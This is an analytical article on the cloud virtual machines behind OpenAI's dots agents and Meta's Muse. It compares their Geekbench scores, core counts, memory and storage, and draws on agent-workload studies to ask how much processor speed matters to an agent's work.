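The biggest change in Geekbench 7 is that a test runs on many cores, and counts towards the multi-core score, only if the kind of application it imitates would also use many cores. The browser test therefore now counts only towards the single-core score. In version 6 it also counted towards the multi-core score, and the 64-core EPYC machine ran it more than 13 times as fast on all its cores as on one, a gain that real browsers rarely get. John Poole, the founder of Primate Labs, wrote in a blog post quoted in *Geekbench 7 has been released* that many tasks use one core and "pretending otherwise distorts scores".

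Primate Labs also enlarged the files that the tests process and replaced the old reference processor, an Intel Core i7-12700. Signal65 ran Geekbench 6 and 7 on four laptops to see the combined effect of the changes. Single-core scores were 9% to 15% lower in version 7. The multi-core score of a laptop with a Qualcomm chip rose by almost 16%, from 19,764 to 22,871, while an Intel laptop's fell by about 2%. No single factor could convert version 6 scores to version 7 scores for all four laptops, but version 6 results can still show how the EPYC 9V74 behaves when many cores work together.

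### Why nine cores are not nine times as fast

Many jobs include steps that only one core can do. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on one core, and 5 of those seconds go on work that can't be divided. Nine cores can share the other 95 seconds, which then take 10.6 seconds. The whole job takes 15.6 seconds, so it runs 6.4 times as fast. Even with unlimited cores it could never run more than 20 times as fast, because the 5 seconds remain. This is Amdahl's law. If p is the share of the work that can be divided and n is the number of cores:

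speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ n)

The speedup from using more cores varies widely between tests. In Geekbench 6, the 64-core EPYC machine rendered a 3D scene 51 times as fast on all cores as on one, and compiled software 34 times as fast. It processed text only 1.3 times as fast. Its overall score was 12 times as high on all cores as on one.

Cores also compete for the third-level cache and main memory they share. A test's data may fit in the cache when one core runs the test but not when several do, and the cores then wait for main memory.

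Processors usually slow down when more cores are busy, to stay within their power limit. If an EPYC 9V74 ran at 3.7GHz for the single-core tests and fell to its base speed of 2.6GHz for the multi-core ones, nine cores could do at most 6.3 times the work of one. A nine-core virtual machine can't slow an 80-core chip that much by itself, but other busy virtual machines on the same host could.

Finally, the operating system may be counting hardware threads rather than physical cores. The August 2025 machine had four physical cores with two threads each. It rendered the 3D scene 5.8 times as fast on all eight threads as on one, so using the second thread on each core improved performance by at least 46%. Compiling software was 4.9 times as fast. The overall score was 3.8 times as high, which would be a poor gain for eight cores but is a good one for four.

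### What the dots run's ratio of 5.7 can reveal

In the reported dots run, the multi-core score of 9,435 is 5.7 times the single-core score of 1,667. With perfect scaling, nine cores would have scored nine times as much as one, so the machine reached 63% of that.

Nine whole cores could easily produce this ratio. They would do so if about 7% of the work in a typical test couldn't be split between cores and nothing else limited the speedup. Nine hardware threads could also produce it, though less easily. They would occupy four and a half physical cores, and each would have to do 1.26 times the work of a core running one thread. A core with two busy threads can do that when the work divides well, but the work in some of the tests probably doesn't.

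The Ryzen AI Max+ 395 is known to have 16 cores with two threads each. Its Geekbench 7 multi-core score is 10 times its single-core score, or 62% of perfect scaling across those cores. This percentage normally falls as the number of cores rises, so nine whole cores should achieve more than 62%. The percentage for the dots run is almost the same as the Ryzen's.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much better. Suppose a second thread adds 25% to a core's output, so that the Ryzen's 16 cores do the work of 20. The Ryzen's ratio of 10 then means about 5% of the work can't be divided. At that percentage, nine whole cores would give a ratio of 6.3, and nine threads on four and a half cores would give 4.5. The dots run's ratio falls between these estimates, somewhat closer to the one for nine whole cores. If each of the nine cores ran 15% slower under load, that estimate would drop from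 6.3 to 5.7.

The machine therefore probably had access to more than four and a half cores during the test. This doesn't show how many cores OpenAI had allocated to it, because a nearly empty host can give a machine more than its guaranteed share.

Smaller machines in the public database have the same ambiguity. Geekbench Browser's *Latest Geekbench 6 CPU Results (Page 30)* (2025) lists two virtual machines with a generic EPYC label and "2 cores" whose multi-core scores are 1.2 and 1.3 times their single-core scores. For others with the same label and core count, in Geekbench Browser's *Latest Geekbench 6 CPU Results (Page 90)* (2025), the ratio is about 1.7. The first two machines may each have had two threads of one core, and the others two separate cores, but a busy host could also have slowed the first two.

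An error in either score also changes the ratio. If another customer's work had slowed the single-core tests by 10%, the single-core score would have been 1,852 without the interference, and the ratio only 5.1. Version 7 also uses different sets of tests for the two scores. This probably matters less, because leaving out any one of the 16 single-core tests in the August 2025 entry would change their geometric mean by less than 2%.

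### How much results vary between runs

Geekbench scores vary little between runs on a machine with no other users. One laptop owner's five Geekbench 6 results on Geekbench Browser ranged from 2,478 to 2,500 for single-core and from 12,609 to 12,671 for multi-core, a spread of less than 1% for both.

Results from virtual machines can vary far more. SPEC (2025), which publishes standard processor tests, has results from a virtual machine that Hewlett Packard Enterprise ran on an AMD EPYC server. A route-planning test that depends heavily on memory speed took 391 seconds in the fastest of three runs and 486 in the slowest, a difference of 24%. Three other tests varied by 6% to 8%. The company was testing its own server for publication, so it presumably kept other work off the host as far as it could.

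On a public cloud, competition from other customers and limits on processor time add to the variation. A test that needs more memory than the virtual machine has can also add to it, because Linux may move data to the much slower disk or stop the program.

Cloud results can still be consistent. Two 64-core EPYC 9V74 machines on Azure had single-core Geekbench scores of 2,107 and 2,098, less than half a percent apart. But machines this large take up most of a host and so share it with few other virtual machines, whereas a nine-core machine could share its host with many.

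Testers commonly average three runs, as Signal65 did with its laptops. The product-testing site RTINGS also leaves two minutes between runs, according to *Our Laptop Performance Tests*. Three runs are enough for a laptop, but the number needed for a fair comparison depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. By a common statistical rule, each machine needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² runs, where s is the typical spread between runs and d is the gap. With a spread of 10%, similar to that of SPEC's route-planning test, detecting a 10% gap takes 16 runs on each machine, and a 30% gap takes two. A sixfold gap would be obvious from a single run on each machine, unless something went badly wrong in one of the runs.

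Runs in quick succession on one virtual machine share a host with the same other virtual machines, so three similar scores may all be too low for the same reason. A better test of dots would spread the runs over several days and several subscribers' machines.

### Is Geekbench a fair test of a server processor?

ServeTheHome, which reviews server hardware, considers version 7 a benchmark for "phones, laptops, and modest workstations". A busy server usually handles many separate requests at once, and its owner wants to know how much work it completes in total. In Geekbench the cores mostly cooperate on one job at a time, so adding cores to a large server soon stops helping. ServeTheHome says scores rise less with core count than in SPEC CPU2026, which is closer to a test of total output. The text-processing test in version 6, with a speedup of 1.3 times on 64 cores, is an extreme case of the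 limited scaling that critics object to.

In the forum thread *Geekbench 6 released and calibrated against Core i7-12700*, someone apparently from Primate Labs replies to the same complaint about version 6. The writer argues that a benchmark showing only the best possible scaling would mislead people who buy processors with many cores, since most of their programs would never reach it. Buyers who know that their software scales well can look at individual test scores or use another benchmark. The writer also rejects a second multi-core score as confusing. This is a good defence of Geekbench as a guide for buying a computer for personal use, but in making it the writer concedes that a company filling a data centre needs a different test.

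The criticism applies more to the host than to a dot's machine. A virtual machine with nine vCPUs and one owner is comparable to a laptop, and opening web pages or running Python scripts is close to what Geekbench tests. But a run on one dot's machine can't show how many dots an 80-core chip could serve at once. To measure that, OpenAI would have to run the tests in dozens of virtual machines on one host at the same time and record how far each score fell.

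## Why did the dots machines score about six times Meta Muse?

The dots machines in the Geekbench results each have nine virtual CPUs, 4.5 times as many as Muse's two, which accounts for much of the gap. But Muse's processor is a generation newer, so the dots machines should lead by less than 4.5 times. The rest of the gap is most likely because Muse's two virtual CPUs share one physical core and something also slowed that core during the test.

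### Muse's machine

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI launched dots. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls this machine the Muse Secure VM but doesn't give its size.

*Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) reports that Meta Muse's machine has two cores and 8GB of memory and runs Ubuntu. The host has an AMD EPYC 9D25, a Turin chip with 128 cores and 256 threads.

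Roach's details probably came from commands run in Muse's terminal. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) reports that one user, Rohan Adwankar, examined his own Muse and found two available processors (using the Linux command `nproc`), 7.7GB of memory and about 100GB of permanent storage. A second user found the same processor count and memory.

The evidence for Muse is better than the evidence for dots, because named people tested machines they knew were Muse's, but it covers only a few accounts. As XenoSpectrum points out, Meta doesn't guarantee these figures to anyone, and two vCPUs aren't necessarily two reserved cores.

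Adwankar's commands ran in a container inside the virtual machine. Meta runs other programs on the same machine, outside the container, to hold the user's passwords, check outgoing traffic and store the agent's work history. A benchmark that Muse starts shares two vCPUs with these programs. They probably need little processor time, but a single busy one could take up to half of a two-vCPU machine, compared with only a ninth of a dot's machine.

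### What did Muse score?

There is no exact Muse score to work from, only the ratio that Downing reported. If the newest dots runs scored about the same as the 9,435 run, Muse's multi-core score would be:

9,435 ÷ 6 ≈ 1,570

This is a rough inference. "About six times" could mean anything from 5.5 to 6.5 times, which would put Muse between 1,450 and 1,720. The newest dots runs may also have scored higher or lower than 9,435, though probably not much higher if they used the same processor, since nine whole cores of an EPYC 9V74 should reach about 10,500. A sixth of that would put Muse at 1,750.

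Downing's headline compares the scores as Geekbench 7 results, but that doesn't confirm that the Muse run used version 7. Muse came out after version 7, so a tester could have used either version. Version 7 changed multi-core testing, which Khullar's report summarized as getting "a reality check", so a version 6 score for Muse would make the ratio unreliable. The difference in versions would be unlikely to produce a sixfold gap, though, since it changed multi-core scores by at most 16% on Signal65's laptops.

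Differences in how the testers ran the program are harder to rule out. One tester might have averaged several runs while another posted the best of ten, or Muse might have been running another task during the test.

### How much of the gap do the cores explain?

The simplest calculation divides the sixfold lead by the ratio of core counts:

6 ÷ (9 ÷ 2) = 1.33

On this calculation, each dots core contributed a third more to the score than each Muse core. But that understates the difference in core speed, because a ninth core adds less to a multi-core score than a second core does. The dots run's multi-core score was 5.7 times its single-core score. Two whole cores should score about 1.9 times as much as one, if 5% of the work can't be divided between them. So if all the cores were equally fast, the dots machine would score three times as much as Muse's (5.7 ÷ 1.9). To score six times as much,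 it would need cores twice as fast as Muse's.

Muse's cores should be faster. In an October 2025 Geekbench entry, a virtual machine with a Turin processor scored 2,769 in version 6's single-core test, 32% higher than the roughly 2,100 scored by two machines with the EPYC 9V74. The entry gives only a generic processor name, so the chip may not be a 9D25. Hugging Face's *Introducing the AMD 5th Gen EPYC™ CPU* also found that a 128-core Turin chip ran language models about twice as fast as a 96-core Genoa chip, or about 1.5 times as fast per core. The 32% figure is the better guide because most of Geekbench's tests are very different from running a language model.

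A core 32% faster than the one in the dots run would score about 2,200 in Geekbench 7's single-core test, which is roughly what Muse's machine should have scored if nothing had slowed it down.

| What Muse's two vCPUs are | Expected multi-core score | Expected lead for dots |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole cores | about 4,200 | 2.2 times |
| Two threads of one core | about 2,700 | 3.5 times |
| Inferred from Downing's ratio | about 1,570 | 6 times |

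The second row assumes that a second thread adds 25% to a core's output. The figures are approximate, but the gap between 2,700 and 1,570 is too large to come from rounding. Muse's machine seems to have had less than one Turin core's processing power during the test.

### What could have slowed Muse down?

The first possible explanation is that Muse's two vCPUs share one core, which would be usual for a cloud machine of this size. That would cut Muse's expected score from 4,200 to 2,700, still leaving a factor of 1.7 unexplained.

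A low clock speed alone can't explain that factor. The chip would have to run at less than 60% of the speed behind the 2,200 estimate, and even the EPYC 9V74's base speed is 70% of its boost speed. AMD also makes some 128-core Turin chips with smaller cores, and the name 9D25 doesn't indicate which kind Meta uses, but the boost speed of the smaller cores is only about 10% lower.

Meta may limit how much processor time each Muse gets, either for the whole virtual machine or for the container inside it. A limit of about 70% of one vCPU's time would lower the score to the inferred level. Meta hasn't announced such a limit, but it has good reason to stop free users from running heavy programs all day.

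Competition from other virtual machines would have a similar effect, and Muse's hosts were probably busier than OpenAI's. Muse had been open to the public for three weeks when Downing's article appeared, while dots had been out for less than a day. The gap could have narrowed since September as dots gained users, even if neither company changed its machines.

Machines with the same listed hardware can score very differently. A December 2025 entry on Geekbench lists the same hardware and operating system as the two-core EPYC machine that scored 448 in March 2026, but its single-core score is 1,633, or 3.6 times as high. The faster machine compressed 232.5MB of files a second, compared with 58.3MB for the slower one, and was more than five times as fast in the route-finding test. The two machines may have different chips listed under the same generic processor name, but a busy host or a limit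 on processor time could also have caused much of the gap.

A user's machine doesn't always stay on the same host, either. Adwankar saw Meta replace his virtual machine during an update and attach his permanent storage to the new one. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's talk about sandboxes for agents, describes a scheduler that can restore an agent's work wherever there is capacity. The talk wasn't specifically about dots, but if dots work this way, the same user could get a fast result one day and a slow one the next.

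Muse's single-core score would help to separate these explanations. If its multi-core score is 1,570, each explanation predicts a different single-core score.

| Explanation | Expected single-core score |
|---|---|
| Two whole cores, both running slowly | about 830 |
| Two threads of one core that is running slowly | about 1,270 |
| A limit on the machine's total processor time, below one full vCPU | about 1,570 |

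The two scores in the last row are the same because a single busy thread already uses up the whole allowance. Someone with a Muse account could get this number in a few minutes, but they would need to repeat the test at different times of day. If the host were busy only during the multi-core tests, two whole cores could look like two threads of one core.

### Why is the memory so similar?

The two machines are much closer in memory than in processors, and Muse's has more storage.

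| | dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| vCPUs | 9 | 2 |
| Memory | about 10GB | about 8GB |
| Memory per vCPU | 1.1GB | 4GB |
| Storage | 32GB | about 100GB |

Muse's 4GB of memory per vCPU is an ordinary ratio for a rented cloud server. If each vCPU is one thread, a 256-thread chip has room for 128 Muse machines, which would need 1,024GB in total. That is a normal amount for a large server, so the processor and memory would fill up at about the same time. Under the same assumption, the 17 dots machines that fill an EPYC 9V74 would use only 165GB.

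Meta can probably fit more machines than that, because Adwankar found that his virtual machine returned unused memory to the host. It is unknown whether OpenAI's machines do the same.

The memory figures also may not be directly comparable. XenoSpectrum reported that Muse's browser runs in a separate virtual machine, while HardverFokusz.hu reported that the dots machine came with Chromium installed. A browser with several pages open can easily use 2GB. If a dot's browser runs on the tested machine, the dot may have no more memory left for its other programs than Muse has, despite the larger total.

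Muse probably has more storage because its machine "houses both the agent and a person's data", according to Meta's launch announcement (2026). The 100GB is a maximum, though, so Meta doesn't have to set aside that much physical disk for a user who has saved only a few documents.

### Do price and audience explain the difference?

At launch, OpenAI offered dots only to paying subscribers and presented them largely as a tool for work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the technology journalist Casey Newton, whose dot answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped fill in an insurance document. Newton estimated that it did two hours of work with 15 minutes of effort from him.

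Muse is a consumer product with a free tier, which Meta launched in the United States on phones and the web, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a speech that Muse would be free "for a huge number of tokens" (quoted in Reece, *Muse’s mission*, 2026). Meta expects to earn its money later from a small fee on purchases. On 21 October Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

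At that scale, the number of vCPUs per machine matters a lot. If a million of those users ran their machines at once, and each vCPU had its own thread on a 256-thread chip, Meta would need about 7,800 chips for machines with two vCPUs and about 36,000 for machines with nine. The real numbers would be lower if Meta lets several machines share a thread, but a free service still has a motive to keep its machines small. OpenAI had far fewer dots to run in September, and the cheapest consumer plan that included them cost $100 a month.

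The kind of work could also matter. DoNews listed programs for 3D modelling and video editing on the dots machine, and these can keep nine cores busy, unlike a task such as booking a restaurant.

Price is a weaker explanation for the amount of memory. Memory is harder to share than processor time, so a company cutting costs for a free product should want to cut memory first. But Meta gives each free user almost as much memory as a dot has. According to Reece, OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT Work also came with an 8GB server when people used it from a phone. Perhaps an agent's computer needs 8GB to 10GB whether the user or the company pays for it.

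Neither company appears to have linked the size of its machines to price or audience. XenoSpectrum notes that Meta hasn't said whether the machine differs between plans, or how it performs when demand is high. OpenAI hasn't published its machines' specifications. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at the launch to expect a "mass-market" product for billions of people someday, but he was talking about the product, not the computer behind it.

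The expansion of dots to the $20 Plus plan in December makes it possible to check whether OpenAI varies the machine by subscription price. If a Plus subscriber's dot shows fewer vCPUs than a Pro subscriber's on the same day, price probably plays a part. If both show nine vCPUs, their benchmark scores could still differ, because OpenAI could give the cheaper plan a smaller share of the same cores.

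## How much does the virtual machine's processor matter to an agent's work?

The processor in a dot's virtual machine matters little for most everyday jobs, because the machine spends most of its time waiting for the model to write the next command or for a website to respond. Its sixfold lead over Muse in Geekbench would shorten a job noticeably only if processor work took up much of the job's time and the software could spread that work over all nine cores. Memory and storage can matter more, since a job that runs out of either may fail.

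### Which tasks would gain from nine cores?

| Task | What mostly limits its speed | Gain from nine cores | What could run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering email, updating a calendar | The model | Almost none | Nothing |
| Researching a topic across websites | Websites and the model | Small | Memory, if dozens of pages stay open |
| Adding up a spreadsheet | The model | Small | Nothing, at ordinary sizes |
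| Converting a folder of documents | The processor | Large, if several convert at once | Nothing, usually |
| Compiling a large program | The processor | Large | Memory and storage |
| Running a program's tests | The processor, or waits built into the tests | Large only if the tests run in parallel | Memory |
| Editing video, rendering a 3D scene | The processor | Large | Storage for video, memory for complex scenes |
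| Analysing a very large dataset | Memory | Depends on the software | Memory and storage |

How much extra cores help depends on how well the work can be divided among them. Rendering a 3D scene divides well, while processing text and displaying web pages hardly do. An agent's typical script, a few lines of Python that open a file and add up a column, is closer to text processing.

### From a faster processor to a faster task

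Let s be the share of a task's time that the slower machine spends on processor work, and k the number of times faster the other machine does that work. Everything else takes as long as before, so:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a whole task instead of a set of cores.

| Share of time on processor work (s) | Speed-up if k = 2 | Speed-up if k = 6 |
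|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 0.5 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 1.8 times | 4 times |

A ten-minute job with s = 0.1 contains one minute of processor work. A processor six times as fast cuts that minute to ten seconds, and the job still takes 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

For most tasks k is well below 6, because the sixfold ratio comes from tests that can use every core. For a script that uses only one core, k is the ratio of the single-core scores. The dots run scored 1,667, and the possible explanations for Muse's low multi-core score imply a single-core score between 830 and 1,570, so k would be between 1.1 and 2. If nothing slowed Muse's newer core, it should score about 2,200, and the script would run about a quarter slower on a dot.

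s has to come from the slower machine. Suppose a task takes 100 seconds on the faster machine, including 10 seconds of processor work. On a machine whose processor is a sixth as fast, those 10 seconds become 60 and the task takes 150. The faster machine therefore finishes the task 1.5 times as fast, although processor work takes up only a tenth of its time.

### How much of an agent's time goes on processor work?

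Researchers have mostly measured how long an agent's tools run, as opposed to how long it waits for the model. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the set-up most like a dot's: an Azure virtual machine with 24 vCPUs of an AMD EPYC chip, and a remote model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (first titled *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*), Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five kinds of agent on two servers with different accelerators.

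Two other studies used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) paired it with open models on five benchmarks, and *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 144 runs in which it fixed bugs in real software.

| Study | Workload | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Web search | 10.5% |
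| Choi and colleagues | Coding | 39% |
| Choi and colleagues | Answering questions from a local document index | 62% |
| Raj and colleagues | Maths with an online calculator | 12–23% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding | 25–65% |
| Raj and colleagues | Answering questions from a local document index | 81–89% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Data analysis (DABStep benchmark) | 2–4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Software engineering | up to 18% |
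| Yuan and colleagues | General assistant tasks | up to 29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding, excluding start-up | 20–35% on average |

In the coding results, the tools' share of the running time ranges from under 18% to 65%, partly because it depends on the speed of the model. The 65% comes from the server with the faster accelerator, where the model finished sooner and the tools made up more of the total time. Raj and colleagues also used only models with up to 32 billion parameters. A larger model that reasons for longer before each command would lower the tools' share.

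Two of that paper's five authors work at Intel, which sells server processors and benefits from the finding that processors hold agents back. But one of them, Souvik Kundu, also co-wrote the paper by Yuan and colleagues, which has some of the lowest shares in the table. The choice of workload and model probably explains more of the difference than who employs the authors.

Time in tools also overstates the processor's work, because it can include waiting. The 29% for general assistant tasks came largely from web searches and page downloads. Yuan and colleagues also counted a sub-agent, a second agent that the first one starts, as a tool, so some of that 29% is time in the model. Choi and colleagues timed calls to web services separately. In web search, these calls took 49% of the time, in addition to the 10.5% in the table.

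The runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded show how large the overstatement can be. Processor use averaged 13% of a single core with one model and 8% with the other. A program limited by the processor keeps at least one core fully busy, so such programs can have run for at most about 13% of the time. The share of active time taken by tools ranged from none to 86% across individual tasks.

That 13% comes from a fast Intel desktop chip. If a dot were equally fast, a coding task that took it 100 seconds would take 113 seconds on a machine half as fast and 165 seconds on one a sixth as fast. The 113-second figure is more realistic for a comparison with Muse, because most commands in such a task would not use nine cores.

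### What happened when researchers added cores

Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of cores directly in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They recorded a coding model's replies on 39 command-line tasks, then replayed them on an Intel desktop processor under different settings, so the agent ran identical commands each time. They subtracted the model's time from the results.

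Going from one core to four made the median task only 1.03 to 1.05 times as fast, and going from four to eight made almost no further difference. Raising the clock speed from 2.5GHz to 5.5GHz helped more, but made the median task only 1.15 times as fast. By the speed-up formula, a clock 2.2 times as fast gives that result if about a quarter of the task's running time depends on clock speed. Adiletta and colleagues did not establish what took up the rest of the time, though downloads, disk access and fixed pauses are likely candidates.

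This is the best evidence that a single agent has little use for nine cores, but it covers only one small model and one set of tasks, and a task such as rendering a film would give a very different result.

Extra cores can help far more when several jobs run at once. Choi and colleagues started a new request every two seconds, with all requests sharing the same cores. Going from two cores to eight made question-answering from a document index 13 times as fast, because searches had to queue for the processor when there were only two cores. Web search became only 1.04 times as fast. Coding became 1.88 times as fast, but only 1.09 times as fast when the model's replies took three times as long.

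A dot with one owner and one job rarely has such a queue, but it could if its owner gave it several jobs at once or the model started several sub-agents that all ran tests. Nine cores would then be much more useful than two.

The coding result also suggests that processors will matter more as models get faster. If OpenAI halved the time its model takes to reply, the work on the virtual machine would take just as long as before and make up a larger share of each task's total time.

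### Desktop tasks and the gain from a better model

Studies of agents that work through a screen disagree about where the time goes. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes took only 1% to 3% of the time, and calls to models took nearly all the rest. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, which are now old models.

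*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used OSWorld tasks, but found that the desktop environment took more than 70% of the time. The agents' designs may explain part of the difference. Both agents in the 2025 test called a large model at least twice in most steps, once to plan the action and once to judge or review it, while the newer agent used a simpler loop. The desktop time may also include waiting for programs to open, so the 70% figure does not measure processor work.

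By OpenAI's own figures, a better model can cut the time per task almost in half. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 and scored 72.6%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI attributes the gain to the model. The times come from what OpenAI calls latency simulations, and the scores from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, so a dot on the live web could take more or less time.

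Cutting 75 minutes to 40 is a speed-up of 1.9 times. A processor six times as fast could produce that speed-up only if processor work took up 56% of the original 75 minutes. If it took up 10%, even an infinitely fast processor would save only seven and a half minutes.

The software between the model and the machine matters too. OpenAI updated that software in Codex, its coding agent, when it launched Astra. It says Astra and the update together made tasks on another benchmark, Mind2Web, 1.9 times as fast.

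### When would 10GB of memory or 32GB of storage run out?

Typical agent work fits comfortably in 10GB of memory. Chang and colleagues found a median peak of 0.8GB in the isolated environments where their agents worked. In the coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded, the agent's software needed about 185MB, and memory use briefly reached 4GB in the heaviest tasks. Memory use depended more on the project than on the agent. Running commands for a medical-imaging library took it to 4GB, while a video-streaming tool needed 291MB.

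Some work would not fit in a dot's memory. One session that Chang and colleagues measured peaked at 28GB while compiling and testing software, nearly three times a dot's total. The document index that Choi and colleagues searched used 98GB. Even their web-search tool used about 13GB, mostly for software libraries, though one copy served many requests.

Using all nine cores can exhaust the memory. Compiling a program often involves running one process per core, each working on a different source file and needing its own memory. With nine running, each has at most about 1.1GB, because the browser and the operating system also use memory. A large program might therefore compile on four cores but run out of memory on nine.

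A dot's 32GB of storage is enough for documents and most scripts, but large software projects use it up quickly. In the AgentCgroup study, the ready-made task environments, each containing a project and the software it depends on, averaged 3.5GB, and the largest was 17.3GB. Two environments of that size would not fit on a dot's virtual machine. Neither would an hour of video at 100 megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-quality footage, which takes up 45GB before any editing.

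When memory runs out, Linux usually stops a program. The model may then get an error and try again with a smaller piece of the data, which takes longer but can work. If Linux stops the agent's own software, the dot could lose its place in the task.

Resources can affect whether an agent succeeds as well as how fast it works. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were 6 percentage points higher on the machines with the most resources than on those with the fewest. Extra resources mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, success rates rose by nearly 4 percentage points, and the tasks that improved included some that need a lot of memory.

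Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench now gives each task enough processor capacity and memory that neither should affect the scores. Real users don't get that allowance, so a smaller machine could cause a dot to fail at a job that the same model completes in a benchmark.

### Faults that a faster processor would not fix

In an early hands-on review of dots, the 钛媒体 reviewer found that his dot's cloud computer lagged when he took it over. A busy processor could have caused the lag, but so could a slow connection, because every click has to travel to the data centre and the updated picture has to come back. If the connection was the cause, more cores would not have reduced the lag.

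Other delays come from the user. Casey Newton still had to do 15 minutes of work himself, which a faster machine would not shorten. The dot that prepared a forgotten invoice had to wait for its owner's approval before sending it. Such waits can be far longer than the work itself. In records of agents in commercial use, Chang and colleagues found sessions that were idle for minutes to hours between steps.

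The model's mistakes also waste time, and OpenAI warns users to expect them from dots. When Yuan and colleagues tested other agents on a set of data tasks, one model tried to edit files 2,757 times, and 95% of the attempts failed. In its worst run, it went through 786 rounds of issuing a command and reading the result. A faster processor would have saved only a little time on each failed attempt.

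An agent can also finish a task but take far more steps than it needs. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they expected a person to do in under 30 seconds. Of the 16 agents they examined, even the best took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those agents are more than a year old, and newer models waste fewer steps. Still, cutting an unnecessary step saves the model's time as well as the machine's.

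### Why chipmakers sell processors for agents

Chipmakers are selling to companies that run huge numbers of agents. These companies care about how many agents fit on a server and how much power they use, even if a faster core would barely speed up any one agent. They also pay for virtual machines that are idle while the model writes, and for expensive accelerators that can be idle if tools are slow to return results.

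In October 2026, AMD published Helion, a design for a rack of servers for AI agents. The largest version holds 128 chips with 256 cores each and no accelerators, according to *AMD puts 32,768 CPU cores in a rack built for AI agents* (Stan, 2026). AMD promotes Helion for the number of agents it can run per watt, and partner companies were due to offer systems in November.

AMD profits if customers believe that agents need many cores. The number of agents per rack depends heavily on how many cores each one gets. With nine whole cores per agent, 32,768 cores would serve about 3,600 agents. At half a core each, the assumption in the investor estimate on Sina, they would serve about 65,500. A figure for agents per watt is therefore meaningful only with a description of what the agents are doing and how much delay their users will accept.

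A computer running many agents may run out of memory before it runs out of processing power. Zheng and colleagues calculated that a computer with 24 cores and 128GB of memory could hold only 32 to 64 coding agents if each had its peak memory reserved, and that its cores would then be no more than 36% busy. For work like that, a buyer would gain more from extra memory, or from software that shares it better, than from extra cores.

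Agents also slow each other down when they run side by side. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents on eight cores, the median task took 16% to 20% longer than with one agent on one core. Each agent had its own core, but they all competed for shared cache and memory. A rack's capacity is therefore lower than a test of one agent would suggest.

Arm, whose designs compete with AMD's, published its own comparison a week after the Helion announcement. In *Arm claims AGI CPU delivers double the performance per rack*, Uko (2026) reports that Arm's AGI CPU, a server processor, beat AMD's EPYC 9755 by an average of 20% per chip across seven agent workloads. Arm also claims nearly twice the performance per rack.

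Arm modelled the rack result instead of measuring a full rack. A 20% lead per chip becomes a lead of nearly 100% per rack only if a rack can hold about 1.6 times as many Arm chips. Most of the claimed advantage therefore depends on assumptions about space, power and cooling. The EPYC 9755 is a Turin chip, one generation older than the chips in Helion.

Uko's headline calls the analysis independent, but Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI. The involvement of two companies that run agents on a large scale makes the workloads more likely to be realistic, but Arm still has an interest in choosing a test that its chip does well on.

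The EPYC Turin processors that OpenAI pairs with its Jalapeño chips do a different job from the processor in a dot's virtual machine. A host processor of this kind prepares requests for the accelerators, which includes splitting text into tokens, and passes the results on. Adiletta and colleagues cite a measurement in which splitting text into tokens took up to 49% of the wait for a model's first token. A faster host could therefore shorten the wait for the model, but it wouldn't speed up the user's Python script, which runs on the virtual machine.
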